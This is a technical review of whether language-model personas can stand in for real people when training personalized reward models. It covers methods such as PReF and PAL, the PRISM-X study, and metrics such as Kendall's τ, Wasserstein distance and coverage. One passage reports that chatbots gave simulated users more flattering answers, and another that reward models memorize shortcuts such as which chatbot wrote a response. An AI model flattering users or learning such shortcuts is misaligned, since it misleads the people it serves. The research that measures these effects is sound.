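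*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) ran a swap test on human labels. The method gives a language model examples of one evaluator's judgments and asks it to predict that person's other judgments. With eight examples, it correctly predicted 50.1% of harmlessness labels and 52.5% of helpfulness labels. When the examples came from other evaluators, those figures fell to 46.0% and 48.3%, which indicates a small but real individual signal.

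Personalizing the predictions was also much less useful than knowing how most evaluators labeled an item. On items where at least two of the three evaluators agreed, the majority label matched individual labels 79.8% of the time for harmlessness and 76.7% for helpfulness, compared with 49.0% and 52.7% for the personalized predictions. The comparison somewhat favors the majority label, which must match at least two-thirds of the labels on these items. But on harmlessness, guessing each evaluator's most common label also did slightly better than the personalized predictions, at 50.2%.

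### Gains on new pairs and new users

The most direct control is to compare a personalized reward model with a pooled one on data that neither has seen:

gain = accuracy of the personalized model − accuracy of the pooled model

The expected gain is zero for coin flips and for arbitrary but fixed labels. If the gain for the personas is clearly above zero, they differ in ways that at least one method can learn.

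New data is essential because reward models memorize. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same pooled reward model on 25 random subsets of a dataset and compared its predictions for each pair with and without that pair in the training data. They did this for PRISM and for the English part of Community Alignment, a newer dataset of human choices. On PRISM, the models relied heavily on recognizing which chatbot had written a response. On Community Alignment, they memorized the choices of less educated users, nearly all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment.

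A personalized model has even more opportunity for such shortcuts, because it also receives the user's identity. Suppose a persona prefers A to B and B to C, and both pairs are in the training data. The model can then use transitivity to predict that the persona prefers A to C, without any understanding of the persona's tastes. The developer should therefore hold out whole prompts, with all their responses. To find out whether the model can serve people who join later, the developer should also hold out some personas, let the model learn about each from a few pairs, and test it on prompts it hasn't seen.

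### A few shared tastes

Twenty preference pairs are far too few to train a reward model for one person from scratch. They can be enough if people's tastes are different mixtures of the same few components, because the developer can learn the components from everyone's choices and then estimate only that person's mixture. For a difference between personas to be learnable in this way, a persona's choices on some pairs have to reveal its mixture, and that mixture has to predict its choices on other pairs.

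Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, build a reward model on this assumption. Their method, PReF, gives user i the reward

rᵢ(x, y) = Σⱼ λᵢⱼ φⱼ(x, y)

Here φⱼ(x, y) is the score of response y on shared feature j, and λᵢⱼ is the weight, which can be negative, that user i gives to that feature. The Bradley–Terry model turns differences in reward into choice probabilities as usual.

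Suppose the only two features are brevity and formality. The blunt answer to the bus driver scores 1 point higher on brevity and 0.5 points lower on formality than the answer with five headings. If his persona's weights are 1.5 for brevity and −1 for formality, the gap in reward is 1.5 × 1 + (−1) × (−0.5) = 2, so it picks the blunt answer 88% of the time. For a persona with weights of −1 and 1, the gap is −1.5, so it picks the blunt answer 18% of the time.

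Shenfeld and colleagues learn the features from the labels, so nobody has to name them in advance. They arrange the labels in a matrix with a row for each user and a column for each pair. Singular value decomposition approximates this matrix with a few recurring patterns, which provide starting values for the weights and features. Training then adjusts both to fit the choices, with a penalty on large weights because the solution isn't unique. For instance, doubling every feature score and halving every weight leaves all the predictions unchanged.

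Each persona needs to label only a small share of the pairs. Shenfeld and colleagues created 1,500 personas from the profiles of PRISM participants and had GPT-4o choose for them on 2,262 pairs. Labeling every pair for every persona would have required about 3.4 million labels. They collected labels from 50 personas per pair, about 110,000 in total, or 3% of the full set. That is about 75 labels per persona, from which the method has to estimate only six weights.

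With fewer than ten answers from a new persona, PReF predicted that persona's choices 10–15% better than a pooled model on a standard measure of how well predictions separate preferred responses from rejected ones. The test used new personas and new response pairs, so this is good evidence that these personas differ in learnable ways. PReF can also select the pairs for which its uncertainty about the persona's weights matters most. Fifteen pairs chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 chosen at random.

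Performance improved little beyond six features. GPT-4o made all the choices, so this result doesn't show that human taste in chatbot responses has about six dimensions. Bang and colleagues found in political surveys that language models tend to exaggerate the correlations between a persona's opinions, and stronger correlations mean fewer independent dimensions. Personas may therefore be simpler than people, and easier for a reward model to learn.

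Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers, using features learned from personas that each had two written preferences, such as "concise" and "formal". Each volunteer made 15 choices to set their weights on these features, then chose 15 times between a GPT-4o answer and a version revised to suit them. They preferred the revised version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57–77%.

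That is encouraging for features learned entirely from simulated choices, although the volunteers were Harvard and MIT graduate students and postdocs focused on science and engineering. The experiment also lacked a shuffled-identity control, in which each volunteer would see some revisions made for another volunteer. One of the two answers was always a revision, so some of the 67% could reflect a general preference for revised answers, which this control would have measured.

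### Prototypes, and a dataset with little to learn

PReF had a precursor in *PAL*, by Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), which represents tastes as locations instead of weights. Each user has an ideal point in a space of possible responses and prefers whichever response is closer to it. The method learns K prototypes p₁ to p_K that everyone shares, and places user i at a weighted average of them:

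aᵢ = Σₖ wᵢₖ pₖ, where the weights are never negative and add up to 1

To model a new user, PAL needs only new weights over its K prototypes. With K = 1, everyone has the same ideal point, so PAL becomes a pooled reward model. Measuring the gain from adding prototypes therefore directly tests whether users differ in ways the model can learn.

Chen and colleagues first ran this test on data where they knew two groups of users differed. They took a dataset of human choices between images and added color filters to give the groups conflicting preferences. With the most filtered images, PAL predicted 95.2% of choices correctly, compared with 75.4% for a pooled model. Planting a known difference is a useful check for developers, because a method that can't find it won't find subtler ones.

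On the TL;DR summaries, however, accuracy was 59.28% with one prototype, 59.66% with five and 59.51% with ten. Chen and colleagues suspect that adding prototypes made little difference because of the instructions given to annotators. If a strict rubric defines a good summary, people's labels mostly reflect how well they apply the rubric rather than their own tastes. In one image dataset collected with a rubric, people who judged the same pair agreed 94% of the time.

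The same could happen with personas. If a prompt asks the labeling model which response is "more helpful and accurate for this user", the model may apply those criteria in much the same way for every persona. For their PRISM personas, Shenfeld and colleagues instead instructed the model to consider only which response is better for this user, not which is better in general.

### Responses too similar to disagree about

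Personas with opposite tastes will look alike if the responses give them nothing to disagree about. Suppose a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." One persona would prefer a response that draws on faith, and another would prefer a secular one. If both candidate responses are secular, the first persona has to choose based on some minor difference, and its label won't show that it wanted a response that draws on faith.

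*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) shows that this happens often. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using 60 everyday prompts. For each prompt, people chose among four responses, three of which the researchers had selected to express different values. Most prompts concerned two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values (economic and physical security) to "self-expression" values (individual autonomy).

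People's choices varied widely in every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all the answers were on the secular and self-expression side. These answers matched the preferences of only 41% of people. Four answers sampled from a model included at least one traditional answer for only 15% of prompts on average. Changing the temperature didn't reliably help, since different words can still express the same values.

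These figures limit how much disagreement a developer could observe. Suppose two personas differ only in whether they prefer traditional or secular responses. If 15% of prompts have one traditional response among the four, that response appears in three of the six possible pairs for each of those prompts. The personas can then disagree on only 7.5% of all pairs, and a developer might well dismiss them as near-duplicates.

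Zhang and colleagues propose asking a model for all four responses at once, with the instruction that they "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. With this method, traditional responses appeared for 60% of prompts. If each of those sets had one traditional response, the two personas could disagree on 30% of all pairs.

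The researchers tested whether this makes preferences easier to learn. They prepared three sets of responses to PRISM's prompts: independent samples from one Llama model, the original responses from 21 models, and negatively correlated responses from the same Llama model. GPT-4o then labeled each set according to a single value, such as preferring the more traditional response, so it was in effect a persona with one taste. The researchers used these labels to train chatbots in several ways and had GPT-4o judge whether the trained chatbots expressed that value more than the original chatbot did.

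With independent samples, whether from one model or 21, the trained chatbots won only slightly more often than chance. With negatively correlated responses, they won about 70–90% of the time. The same GPT-4o judge supplied the labels and scored the results, so the experiment doesn't show that real people would prefer these chatbots. But the labeler's preferences were the same in all three conditions, which is strong evidence that the choice of responses alone can make a preference look unlearnable.

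Zhang and colleagues used the new sampling method to collect Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. The median participant made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM. At least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts. A developer can therefore have personas judge the same responses and check whether they disagree about as often as people do, and on the same prompts.

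That comparison also guards against the opposite mistake, overestimating disagreement. If a developer writes one devout and one secular response to every prompt, almost any set of personas will show a lot of learnable disagreement, even on questions where real users would barely notice the difference between the responses.

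## How well does a persona predict the choices of the person it represents?

A personalized reward model could learn the difference between Ida's and Tom's personas perfectly and still give each person what the other wants. To catch this, a developer has to compare the personas' choices with Ida's and Tom's own. This is much harder to arrange than plausibility ratings because it requires real people to judge responses and personas matched to those people. Kirk and colleagues made this comparison for PRISM-X by running the same experiment twice, first with people and then with their personas.

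### One experiment, run twice

In September 2025, the 530 returning PRISM participants, from 52 countries, compared four chatbots:

- Llama 3.1 8B as released
- the same model after training on all PRISM participants' preferences together
- the same model after training on those preferences with a learned vector for each participant
- a Llama model with no extra training, whose prompt described the participant

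Each participant completed four rounds. They could talk about anything in one round, and in the others the subject was something important to them, something controversial, or their emotional wellbeing. In each round, they typed an opening message, saw replies from four chatbots, and chatted with all four for at least two minutes without knowing which was which. They then ranked the chatbots from best to worst and rated each conversation from 0 to 100.

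GPT-4o simulated each participant from a prompt containing the person's demographics, their description of their own values, and the few sentences they had written in 2023 about how an AI model should behave. This is better material than most personas are based on, because it includes the person's preferences in their own words. When the researchers showed participants their old statements, 92% agreed that these still reflected what they wanted.

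GPT-4o did the task in two main ways. In the "judgment" condition, it read the participant's own four conversations and ranked the chatbots. In the "dynamic" condition, it received only the instructions for the round, held its own conversations with the four chatbots, and ranked them. The dynamic condition is closer to what a developer does when no human conversations are available. After excluding rounds with technical errors, Kirk and colleagues had 1,855 rounds from 497 participants to compare.

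### Scoring a predicted ranking

Four chatbots form six pairs. Kendall's τ counts the pairs that the person and the persona put in the same order (C) and in opposite orders (D):

τ = (C − D) / 6

Suppose the bus driver ranks the chatbots A, B, C, D and his persona ranks them B, A, C, D. The rankings agree on five of the six pairs, all but A and B, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. Reversed rankings give −1, and random ones average 0. Each pair in the persona's ranking could serve as a preference label, and the fraction of labels that match the person's is (1 + τ)/2, or 83% here.

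Top-k accuracy is the share of rounds in which the persona's first k places match the person's, in order. Top-1 accuracy measures how often the persona picks the person's favorite. The bus driver's persona fails to pick his or her favorite despite its high τ. With four chatbots, random guessing picks the favorite 25% of the time.

These scores need a realistic upper limit because people aren't perfectly consistent. Kirk and colleagues turned each participant's 0–100 ratings into a ranking and compared it with the ranking the same person gave directly. The agreement between the two rankings is the self-consistency ceiling.

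The study also compared the chatbots' overall popularity by fitting a Plackett–Luce model to the human rankings and to the simulated ones. This model extends the Bradley–Terry model to whole rankings and gives each chatbot one score.

| | Judgment | Dynamic | Self-consistency ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the chatbots' overall human scores | 0.99 | 0.98 | |
| Average Kendall's τ | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
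| Pairs in the same order, calculated from τ | 61% | 56% | 79% |
| Top-1 accuracy | 40.1% | 32.3% | 68.8% |

Guessing would give a top-1 accuracy of 25%, and the ceiling is 68.8%. The judgment condition achieved (40.1 − 25)/(68.8 − 25) ≈ 34% of the possible improvement over guessing, and the dynamic condition (32.3 − 25)/(68.8 − 25) ≈ 17%. Dividing each τ by the ceiling's 0.57 gives similar shares, 39% and 19%.

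The near-perfect correlations come from only four chatbots, but the simulated scores were also close to the human ones in size. Averaging explains much of the contrast, because if a persona is right slightly more often than chance and its mistakes don't favor any chatbot, the mistakes cancel out over 1,855 rounds. The only error in the overall order came in the judgment condition, which ranked the pooled version of the chatbot trained on PRISM preferences above the personalized one. This was the closest contest, with people preferring the personalized version by about 51% to 49%, so a developer deciding whether personalization was worth the effort could have drawn the wrong conclusion from the personas.

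A reward model trained for one person doesn't benefit from averaging across people. If the personas' mistakes were random, more labels could still compensate for them. Under the formula for noisy labels, a developer would need about 20 times as many labels in the judgment condition as with labels that always matched the person's ranking, and about 80 times as many in the dynamic condition. But if a persona is consistently wrong about what someone likes, more labels will only make the reward model reproduce that error more precisely.

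### What the ceiling does and doesn't measure

Participants rated and ranked the same four conversations in the same round, minutes apart. They could remember their ranking when they moved the sliders, which raises the ceiling. They also answered in two formats, and some may have used the sliders carelessly, which lowers it. We can't tell from these data which effect is larger.

The ceiling is also a slightly unfair comparison for the dynamic personas, because they judged different conversations from the ones the participants had. If the bus driver had started again with another question, he might have ranked the chatbots differently. Asking people to repeat the whole round would give a fairer ceiling for that condition.

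On the other hand, a perfect simulator could score higher than the agreement between two noisy answers. Suppose each answer departs at random from the person's usual order, as in the earlier calculation for repeated choices. Then 79% agreement implies that a persona that always gave the usual order would match about 88% of pairs, so the personas would be even further from the limit than the table suggests.

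### Position, topics and manners

Some of the error comes from GPT-4o favoring the chatbot whose conversation came first, even though its prompt included an instruction not to let order affect the ranking. In the dynamic condition, it ranked the first chatbot best in 44.9% of rounds and the last in only 7.2%. In the judgment condition, the figures were 33.8% and 15.0%. Human participants had only a mild bias, toward the last position, which they ranked best 28.6% of the time.

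Kirk and colleagues shuffled the order of the four chatbots every round, so order bias affected them all equally and mostly canceled out in the overall scores, but it remained in every individual ranking. Averaging rankings from several orders would reduce it, so part of the gap between personas and people is probably fixable.

The personas also raised different topics than people did. When the topic was open, GPT-4o tended toward general debates such as universal basic income, remote work and work–life balance. Only humans brought up certain topics, including abortion, Israel and Palestine, British immigration, and events too recent to be in GPT-4o's training data. Messages were far more alike across personas than across people, especially on emotional wellbeing. If a developer has personas write the prompts as well as judge the responses, the reward model's training data may include few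 examples of what people most want to discuss.

Topic choice doesn't explain the poor rankings. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the participant's real opening message and let it continue the conversation by itself, τ stayed at about 0.1 and top-1 accuracy at about 32%.

How the personas conversed may matter more. They wrote polished prose, repeated phrases from their profiles, and kept agreeing with the chatbots. GPT-5.4 scored sycophancy on a ten-point scale, and simulated users averaged 3.41, compared with 1.18 for people. In response, the chatbots gave the personas more flattering and much more opinionated answers than they gave people. A persona in the dynamic condition was therefore ranking chatbot behavior that the real participant had not seen.

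The personas did roughly match people in how strongly they favored longer, more specific and more sycophantic conversations. Most participants share these tastes, so a persona can reproduce them without any information about the individual.

### Predicting the average person

Suppose people on average rate three responses 80, 50 and 20 out of 100, while the bus driver rates them 60, 70 and 20. A persona that predicts the average for everyone will have a correlation of 0.76 with his ratings, even though it contains nothing about him and gets his favorite wrong. His ratings differ from the average by −20, +20 and 0, but the persona predicts a difference of 0 for all three responses.

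*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reanalyzed four public datasets in which language models had predicted real people's answers, and found that simulated survey respondents largely reproduce the average human answer to each question. In one dataset, GPT-4.1 read a long record of each participant's earlier surveys, including personality measures and economic preferences, and then predicted how 1,728 people would answer 133 new questions. Across questions, the average prediction correlated at 0.774 with the average human answer.

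To test whether the model could predict how people differ, Ahn and colleagues subtracted each question's average human answer from both the real answers and the predictions. They then calculated the squared correlation between the two sets of differences, which they call de-meaned R². It was 4.44%, so the predictions accounted for less than a twentieth of the variation in people's answers to the same question. In the other three datasets, it was between 1.8% and 10.8%.

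The 4.44% is small but well above chance. When the researchers reassigned each participant's predictions to someone else in the same study, the figure never rose above 0.036% in 10,000 attempts. Still, the persona predicted answers less accurately than other people's average answer to the same question, which scored 76.9 out of 100 compared with 75.8 for GPT-4.1. The average was also more accurate in the other three datasets, by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

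This baseline requires human answers to the same questions, which a developer using personas may not have. In reward learning, a pooled reward model serves as a similar baseline, and a persona has to outperform it to be worth using in a personalized system.

### The same check on PRISM-X

Kirk and colleagues compared their personas with random rankings, but their results also allow a comparison with the average person. Suppose a developer ignored the profiles and gave every participant the most popular ranking: the personalized chatbot, then the pooled one, the original, and the one with the descriptive prompt. The expected τ is the average, over the six pairs, of how much more often people chose the higher-ranked chatbot than the lower-ranked one. Using the win rates from the fitted Plackett–Luce model, that is

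(0.02 + 0.18 + 0.30 + 0.16 + 0.28 + 0.14) / 6 = 0.18

The same fixed ranking would pick the participant's favorite a little under a third of the time. It would beat the dynamic personas on τ (0.11) and roughly tie with them on top-1 accuracy (32.3%).

The dynamic personas' rankings held some information about particular rounds, but position bias and other errors outweighed it. Random rankings in which each chatbot was as popular overall as it was among people would reach a τ of only about 0.04.

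The judgment condition beat the fixed ranking, modestly on τ (0.22) and more clearly on top-1 accuracy (40.1%). But GPT-4o had read the participant's conversations, so it could see which chatbot had misunderstood a question or given an insubstantial answer, and any reader might have ranked that chatbot lower. All the conditions included the person's profile, so the experiment can't separate the effect of knowing the person from the effect of reading the conversations. A control in which GPT-4o ranks the same conversations with another participant's profile would separate the two.

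### How much about a person is there to predict?

Inconsistency in people's answers explains only part of the low de-meaned R². In one of the datasets that Ahn and colleagues used, participants answered the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart, a delayed retest that PRISM-X lacks. Of the variation in how people departed from the average, 61.2% persisted at the retest, and no simulator could be expected to predict the rest. The language model's de-meaned R² in this dataset was 5.28%, about 9% of the achievable maximum.

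Of the 61.2 percentage points of stable variation, 54.8 came from how a given person reacts to a given question, and only 6.4 came from a general tendency to give higher or lower answers than other people. An example would be the bus driver's liking for blunt advice about his son. His age, job and church attendance do little to predict it, and a longer biography may not help much either. People's own earlier answers to the same questions captured 58% of the question-specific variation, and the language model captured about 10%.

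Ahn and colleagues examined several possible improvements:

- More detail helped a little. With GPT-4.1, de-meaned R² was 0.10% with an empty persona, 2.19% with demographics and 4.44% with the full survey record.
- Newer models didn't help. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and others scored between 2.19% and 3.44%.
- Training GPT-4.1 on participants' answers to other questions made its predictions more varied, raising their spread from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But it captured less of the question-specific variation than before (1.71 percentage points, down from 4.31). A measure that only compares distances between populations would count the wider spread as progress.

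Ridge regression, a simpler and standard statistical method, used the same records to predict each person's departure from the average more accurately. It reached a de-meaned R² of 9.00%, twice GPT-4.1's score, though it had the advantage of being trained on other participants' answers to each question. A developer who has some human labels on the pairs of interest may therefore learn more by relating them to people's profiles statistically than by asking a model to play those people.

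These results all concern survey answers, and the exact percentages may not carry over to choices between chatbot responses. The results also depended on the subject. In the retest dataset, the language model recovered 13.4 percentage points of question-specific variation on ten questions about support for policies, but only 0.4 points on the 29 questions outside that task. A profile that records someone's politics might similarly help predict their reaction to a chatbot's answer about taxes, but not to one about recipes.

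### Starting from the person's own judgments

Kirk and colleagues put a profile in GPT-4o's prompt. They call this approach relatively naive and say it doesn't show what better methods can do. The most obvious improvement is to show the model how the person has judged other responses. *SynthesizeMe!* found that such examples helped more than demographics, and *PERSONAJUDGE* also gives the model the person's reasons.

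The study collected 4,200 judgments from 32 professional annotators. Twenty-one compared pairs of responses for helpfulness and 21 for harmlessness, with ten doing both, and each gave 100 judgments per task. They could choose either response or neither. Afterwards, they watched a replay of their work and explained their decisions aloud. The researchers gave the language model examples with or without these explanations and tested its predictions on 60 other pairs for each annotator and task.

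The best result came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, with eight examples and the explanations:

| | No examples | Eight explained examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 48.2% | 58.1% | 9.9 points |
| Helpfulness | 50.0% | 55.8% | 5.8 points |

The gain of 9.9 points is the largest from 64 combinations of model, number of examples and type of information. The average gain was 2.8 points for harmlessness and 1.4 for helpfulness. Because the 9.9-point figure was picked after seeing the results, it probably overstates the gain a developer would get with new annotators.

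The explanations accounted for much of the gain in accuracy. Across models and numbers of examples, accuracy averaged 48.9% for harmlessness and 50.1% for helpfulness when the examples contained only judgments, compared with 50.5% and 53.7% when they also included explanations. Including a log of the annotator's clicks and scrolling, which takes no extra effort to collect, made the predictions worse.

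Part of the improvement also did not depend on whose examples the model was given. On harmlessness, the annotators judged neither response better in 44% of cases, but models without examples chose "neither" in at most 2%. Examples from anyone would show a model that "neither" is a common answer. In the earlier swap test, using the right person's examples added only about four points.

The hardest test is the pairs on which an annotator disagreed with the majority, since a pooled reward model gets these wrong. *PERSONAJUDGE* predicted the annotator's label on 36.7% of these pairs for harmlessness and 36.0% for helpfulness. This is slightly better than picking one of the three labels at random, which would score 33.3%. A majority vote would score zero by definition, as the paper points out. Accuracy was also lower for annotators who disagreed with the majority more often, and they are the people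 who would gain most from personalization.

The study also didn't ask annotators to judge the same pairs again later, so we can't tell how close 58.1% is to the best possible score. And the annotators were professionals deciding which response was more helpful or harmless, rather than which one they would like to receive.

### The price in human data

The method needs more than eight judgments because it first predicts whether the person has a preference and then which response they prefer, drawing eight examples for each step. Some examples can overlap, so the best setting used between 12 and 16 different judgments. The researchers selected these from a pool of 40 judgments per annotator and task to balance the types of answer.

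A judgment took just under a minute, and explaining it took another four and a half to five minutes. At about six minutes each, one person needs roughly four hours to make and explain 40 judgments. Collecting these from 1,000 users at the £12 an hour that PRISM-X paid would cost about £48,000 before fees and staff time. A developer can then generate any number of further labels for each person, but about four in ten would be wrong even at the best accuracy in the study.

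A person could give about 250 plain judgments in the same four hours, which is toward the upper end of the 30 to 300 pairs that Dong and colleagues' best method needed for a new simulated user. A developer who can get four hours of someone's time might therefore do better to train on that person's own labels than to use a persona. *PERSONAJUDGE* doesn't compare the two approaches.

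## Do the personas cover the range of preferences in a real population?

Personas that can't predict individuals may still match the population's overall preferences. Suppose 1,000 personas each predict their own person's choices perfectly, and someone then shuffles the names. Each persona is now matched to the wrong person, but the share of personas preferring each response stays the same. Ahn and colleagues use this kind of shuffle to separate individual fidelity from distributional fidelity, which only requires the predicted answers to each question to have the same average, spread and shape as the real ones. Of the 52 studies they reviewed that applied such predictions, 35 checked nothing beyond averages.

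For some purposes, only the group's overall preferences matter. A pooled reward model learns the same scores before and after the shuffle. A shop choosing between two page designs also needs only the totals. In *PAARS* (2025), Mansour, Perelli and colleagues at Amazon therefore compare simulated shoppers with real ones as groups, and test the simulated shoppers on such choices.

A population's combined preferences may match those of few people in it. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) ranked chatbots separately for 115 active Chatbot Arena users. On average, a user's ranking had a correlation of only 0.04 with the ranking from everyone's votes. Rankings based on one person's votes are noisy, though, which lowers the correlation.

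A personalized reward model can also use personas that don't match any real person. PReF, for example, learned shared features from personas and then estimated each volunteer's weights from the volunteer's own choices. This works only if the personas include the tastes of real users. If all the personas like curt answers equally, the model gets no training signal for a curtness feature. Without that feature, it can't use Ida's choices to estimate how much she likes curt answers.

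### Comparing shares of answers

Suppose a developer asks how long a chatbot's answers should be. Among real users, 50% say short, 30% medium and 20% long. Among the personas, the shares are 80%, 15% and 5%. Total variation distance adds up the differences and halves the sum:

TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ| = ½ (0.30 + 0.15 + 0.15) = 0.30

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of people and personas that give answer i. The result means that 30% of the personas would have to change their answer for the shares to match.

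The 1-Wasserstein distance also counts how far they would have to move. For answers in a fixed order, one step apart, it adds up the gaps between cumulative shares:

W₁ = Σ |Pᵢ − Qᵢ| = |0.50 − 0.80| + |0.80 − 0.95| = 0.45

Pᵢ is the share of people who give answer i or an earlier one, and Qᵢ is the same share for personas. To match the real shares, 15% of the personas would have to move one step, from short to medium, and another 15% two steps, from short to long, for a distance of 0.15 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0.45. Some researchers divide by the largest possible distance, here 2, and would report 0.225.

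The two measures can rank errors differently. Personas with shares of 70/10/20 and 70/30/0 both have a total variation distance of 0.20 from the real users, but their Wasserstein distances are 0.20 and 0.40. The second is larger because that set has too many personas that want short answers and none that want long ones. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) uses the Wasserstein distance for ordered answers and total variation for unordered ones. For a single preference pair, both measures equal the difference in the share that picks A.

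The Wasserstein distance under-penalizes personas that all give a middling answer. In an example from *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), real answers were spread over a ten-point scale, with 37% of people choosing 10, while the model answered 5 about 90% of the time. No real answer can be more than five steps from 5, so the distance stays moderate even though the model's answers have almost none of the real variety.

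Perfect personas wouldn't score exactly zero either, since two samples of people differ by chance. If ten people judge a pair that divides the population evenly, personas with the right 50/50 split will still be off by 0.12 on average. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) provides a benchmark by splitting human answers into random halves. The halves were 0.05 apart on one questionnaire and 0.03 on another, compared with averages of 0.19 and 0.07 between people and language models. On the first questionnaire, the distance between people and models ranged from about 0.04 to 0.36 depending on the simulation setup, so a good result from one setup is weak evidence.

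A developer who needs only the share of people who give each answer might not need personas at all. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) measured models' errors on the General Social Survey, a long-running US poll, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is also 0 for identical distributions. The divergence was 0.056–0.090 when models gave single answers, but 0.011–0.023 when they were asked directly for the spread of a group's answers. However, the models may have seen this poll's published results in training, and no such results exist for new chatbot responses.

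### Twenty-nine tests of real designs

Choosing between designs is closer to reward learning than answering poll questions is. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* used 29 preference tests that different organizations had run on UXtweak, an online research platform. In 78 tasks, 2,073 participants chose among interfaces, page layouts, notifications, illustrations or pieces of text. GPT-4.1 then did the same tasks with the same images and instructions.

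The researchers simulated participants in two main ways. One used a "mega-persona" prompt that described the whole audience's mix of ages, education, personalities and relevant habits, and the model wrote the answers of 20 participants at a time. The other gave each participant a separate persona. The researchers also ran the mega-persona prompt without the audience description.

| | Tasks with significantly different shares | Average normalized entropy |
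|---|---|---|
| Mega-persona with details | 44% | 0.93 |
| Mega-persona without details | 46% | Almost the same |
| One persona per participant | 91% | 0.28 |
| Real participants | | 0.86 |

Normalized entropy is 1 when all options are equally popular and 0 when everyone picks the same one. In a choice between two designs, an entropy of 0.86 corresponds to a split of about 72/28, 0.93 to 65/35 and 0.28 to 95/5. The mega-persona made opinion look more evenly divided than it was, while the separate personas were nearly unanimous.

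Details and a lower temperature each made almost no difference to the mega-persona. With the newer GPT-5.2, 38% of tasks differed significantly, which was not a reliable improvement. But the researchers never removed the details from the separate personas, the kind developers use for reward learning, so the study doesn't show whether details help them. It does show that these personas can represent a population very badly even with details. A likely reason is that the model gives each persona the answer that seems most probable, which is the same for nearly all of them.

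The other 56% of tasks didn't necessarily match. The tests averaged about 71 participants, and if that many people split evenly between two designs, a gap of 11 percentage points wouldn't be significant. More tellingly, the mega-persona's most popular design was also the participants' favorite in only 53% of tasks. All three researchers declare no competing interests, but they are affiliated with the research arm of UXtweak, which recruits human participants for such tests.

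Personas can make predictions worse. In *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (2026), a panel of personas identified the most successful of several headlines 34.6% of the time, compared with 49.2% without personas. Survey studies are more favorable. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) reports that personas usually bring the distribution of answers closer to the real one.

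### Right shares, wrong combinations

A set of personas can match the population's shares on every question and still leave out many kinds of people. Suppose half of real users want short answers, half want formal ones, and the two preferences are independent, so each of the four combinations describes a quarter of users. If half of the personas want short, informal answers and the other half want long, formal ones, the split on each question is still 50/50, and total variation is zero for each. But no persona represents the half of users who want short, formal answers or long, informal ones.

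Opinions tend to be more strongly correlated in language models' answers than in real people's. Bang and colleagues found this in political surveys, and *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) found it across 28 models and 52 attitude questions from the General Social Survey.

A developer can look for such differences by training a classifier to tell people from personas by their full sets of answers. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) did this for 37 language models. The average score was 0.992, which means the classifier would tell a real respondent from a synthetic one about 99% of the time when given one of each. Guessing would score 0.5. But a classifier can score highly because of a difference that hardly matters, and its score doesn't show which people the personas leave out.

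### Nearest-neighbor coverage

Coverage measures this more directly. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, devised it to check whether image generators produce the full variety of real images. Applied to personas, it has three steps:

1. Represent each real user and each persona as a point, so that those with similar tastes are close together.
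2. Draw a circle around each real user that just reaches the user's k-th nearest real neighbor.
3. Count the circles that contain at least one persona.

With N real users, and rₖ(i) as the radius of the circle around user i, this gives

coverage = (1/N) × the number of users i with a persona within rₖ(i)

Suppose ten real users prefer answers of 50 to 500 words, spaced 50 words apart. With k = 1, each circle extends 50 words in both directions. For four sets of ten personas, the table compares coverage with two average distances, the Wasserstein distance (in words) and the Fréchet distance. The Fréchet distance is often used for images and compares only averages and spreads. In one dimension, it is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations.

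| What the personas prefer | Wasserstein distance | Fréchet distance | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each wants 64 words more than a different real user | 64 | 4,096 | 90% |
| Five want 131 words and five want 419 | 64 | About 0 | 40% |
| All want 275 words | 125 | 20,625 | 20% |
| All want 1,050 words | 775 | 621,250 | 0% |

The first two sets have the same Wasserstein distance from the real users. Every persona in the first set is slightly off, while the second set consists of two stereotypes, with no personas near the users who want 50, 200 to 350, or 500 words. The second set still has a nearly perfect Fréchet distance because its average and spread match those of the real users.

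Coverage doesn't measure whether preferences appear in the right proportions, because one persona is enough to cover a circle. A set of personas could have full coverage even if 99% of them wanted short answers. Personas that resemble no real user don't lower coverage either, which is why Naeem and colleagues pair it with a second measure, density.

Coverage also depends on how many users and personas the developer compares. If M personas come from exactly the same population as the N real users, the expected coverage is

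1 − [(N − 1) … (N − k)] / [(M + N − 1) … (M + N − k)]

With 10,000 users, 10,000 personas and k = 5, coverage is about 97%. With the same number of users, it drops to 9.4% for 200 personas and 4.9% for 100. The personas match the real population perfectly in all three cases, but a small set can't fall inside most of the circles. A coverage figure therefore means little without N, M and k, or the coverage that an equally large sample of real people would achieve.

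### Personas among 268,000 Amazon reviewers

*The Persona Fidelity Gap* (ICML 2026) measured the coverage of personas built from real shopping histories. The researchers first trained a Bradley–Terry model with several prototypes, an approach similar to PAL's, on the reviews of about 268,000 Amazon users. This gave each user a position in a space of preferences.

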